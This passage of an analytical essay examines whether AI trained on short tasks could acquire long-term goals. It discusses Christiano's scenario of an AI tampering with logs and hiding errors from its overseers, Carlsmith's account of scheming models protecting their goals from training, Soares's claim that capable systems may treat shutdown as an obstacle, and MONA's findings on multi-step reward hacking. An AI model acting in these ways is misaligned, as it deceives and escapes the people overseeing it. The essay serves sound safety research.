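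This doesn't settle the comparison that Barak and Edelman care about, since people with short-term AIs could build up small advantages too. Chess is a discouraging precedent. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and engines used to beat engines alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. But the rules of chess fix the goal, while a company's human leaders would still have to decide what their AIs should work towards. The chess results don't show whether people would be superfluous for that too.

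### Whether short-term training produces only short-term goals

Barak and Edelman also expect developers to train powerful AIs mostly on short tasks. A system rewarded only at the end of a long task will rarely receive any reward to learn from if every step might lead to a dead end. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, a system acting at random completes 35% of 10-step tasks but only 0.003% of 100-step tasks.

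Self-play largely avoids this problem, because one side wins every decisive game however badly both play. OpenAI trained a Dota 2 agent with rewards only for winning and losing, and it did learn, though slowly. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that games are a special case, since they have few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else.

Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with the training objective. One of their examples is an AI that writes software and also writes the tests for its own future work. It might write a faulty test, accept a low reward now and collect easy rewards later. They think it won't, because its training rewarded each task separately. In the same way, GPT-3 doesn't fill its output with "blah", although each repetition would make the next one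 easier to predict.

OpenAI Five shows how easily short-term training can produce behaviour that serves a distant outcome. Early in a game, its points for gold and towers led it towards winning, even though its objective gave the distant win almost no weight. This doesn't show that the network had adopted winning as its own goal. The program sometimes pursued short-term points when they conflicted with winning.

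### Christiano's reply about tampering

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the essay in a comment headed *Mechanism 1*, arguing that an AI could develop long-term goals even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and judges the code by how it performs in the first hour after release. This rewards good code, but it also rewards code that hides errors, fakes user reports or tampers with logs. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering, labels it as bad behaviour and trains the AI on those labels. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that the company will later discover, which would give it a reason to care about what happens weeks from now.

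Christiano compares this to overfitting and thinks it could happen even without training on the discovered incidents. If 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and the other 95% tamper for short-term gain, a company that removes the tamperers it catches will favour the 5%. If it caught half of the remaining tamperers in each round, the share with long-term goals would rise from 5% to about 63% in five rounds. But this selection can only happen if some systems have long-term goals to begin with.

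Barak answered that companies could give writing, testing and deployment to separate AIs, each with its own simple measure of success, and might not keep training an AI on the results of its deployed work. Christiano agreed that dividing up the work would help. But he thought that if the AIs knew far more than the people in charge, overseeing them would be like asking laypeople to settle arguments between senior engineers. His wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem with roughly the methods then in use. Another commenter doubted that businesses would ignore the danger, since tampering would hurt them too.

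The attacks on KataGo closely match one step of Christiano's argument, that better detection favours harm that takes longer to appear. When quick traps failed against deeper searches, the attacker learned to set slower ones. But from the start, its training had rewarded winning the whole game, and its traps became slower without any change in how far ahead its rewards lay. The attacks therefore provide no evidence about the step in which a system acquires a longer-range goal.

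### Goals that outlast the episode

Joe Carlsmith examines that missing step in the report *Scheming AIs*. He uses "episode" for the period over which training directly rewards or punishes an action's consequences, and asks whether a model could come to care about anything after that period. One reason to expect this is that goals don't usually come with time limits. A model rewarded in training for collecting gold coins might learn "get gold coins" rather than "get gold coins before this episode ends", since both lead to the same behaviour as long as the model can't affect other episodes.

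Training also works against long-term goals. A model that wants a maths problem solved eventually might spend its five minutes writing an appeal to future mathematicians, and training would punish this. Developers can also offer a model fewer coins now in return for more later, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith thinks this could work well on models that do not yet understand they are in training. A model that does understand might refuse the offer to keep training from changing its long-term goal.

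Training could also lengthen a model's goal because a model with a long-term goal would behave well in training for strategic reasons. Carlsmith is less sure about this route, because training changes a network in tiny steps and each step would have to improve the reward. He compares it to turning someone who mostly wants time with their family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting a few brain connections.

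Chess engines provide almost no evidence about either route. The move an engine chooses in one game normally has no effect on the next, so it would choose the same moves whether its goal was to win this game or to win as many games as possible, ever. *Chess bots do not have goals* makes the same argument about actions off the board. A useful experiment would be to train a program on single games and then let it play a match in which it could give up one game to gain an advantage in later ones.

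Carlsmith also argues that people could achieve long-term results with AIs that care only about immediate reward. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally within a year, and an AI suggests one step at a time. If you can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to earn your approval is to suggest good steps, even ones you couldn't have thought of yourself. He accepts that developers may not be able to build AIs with only short-term goals, and that the approach fails if people can't judge the steps. In chess, a person can often follow a forced checkmate once an engine has found it, but the case for a quiet move may depend on far too many variations for anyone to check.

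### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res, argues that a system can finish a long task in a surprising world only if it keeps returning to its target whenever something gets in the way. He calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense and makes no claim about feelings. He says chess engines have a little of it, because an engine that wins however you play is steering the board towards checkmate. He adds that the target need not be the one the developers intended, and that a system good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

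Engines do show this kind of persistence, but the way they do it weakens the further conclusion. A simple engine can start a new search from every position, so it can keep heading for checkmate without carrying a plan from one move to the next. It will also find the best move for either White or Black, depending on whose turn it is. One objection to Soares is that a system good at working out how to achieve X may be just as ready to work out how to achieve Y, and so have no lasting attachment to either. According to a critical review of the post, an AI could also pursue a long-term goal while wanting to act with integrity, and integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

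When Soares wrote the post, he could assume that AI was bad at long tasks. Models are now much better at them, so researchers could test whether the models best at long tasks are also the hardest to redirect. One small result suggests they aren't. In the stock-trading experiment on goal drift, GPT-5.1 was among the models that kept to their goal most reliably and was also the best at switching to a new one.

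### Training with a deliberately short horizon

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is an attempt to get useful long-term work from short-horizon training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA gives it credit only for the reward at that step, so the AI has no incentive to set up a later reward. The reward at each step includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the long run.

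Suppose the overseer of the AI that writes its own tests gives 0.6 points for thorough tests and 0.5 for weak ones, and the AI's code later earns 0.7 points on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the weak ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours weak tests, by 1.5 to 1.3. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, 0.6 and 0.5, so it favours thorough tests even if the overseer hasn't noticed that weak ones make the next step easier.

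*MONA* (2025) tested the method in two-step tasks with language models and in a longer task on a grid. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI sets up a high reward that its designers did not intend, and MONA prevented this. The researcher David Lindner explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that an AI trained with the method can still try to win approval by bad means within a single step.

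The chess transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations was similarly trained on each move separately, while Stockfish supplied the foresight. It played whole games well, which supports the idea that a system can do good long-term work without receiving credit for later results. But its overseer was much stronger than it was, and it still played aimlessly in won positions, where Stockfish's win percentages gave it no guidance. People who oversee an AI more capable than they are would probably leave larger gaps in their judgements. They would also have to decide how much work counts as one step, since an AI could spend a week-long step setting up its reward.
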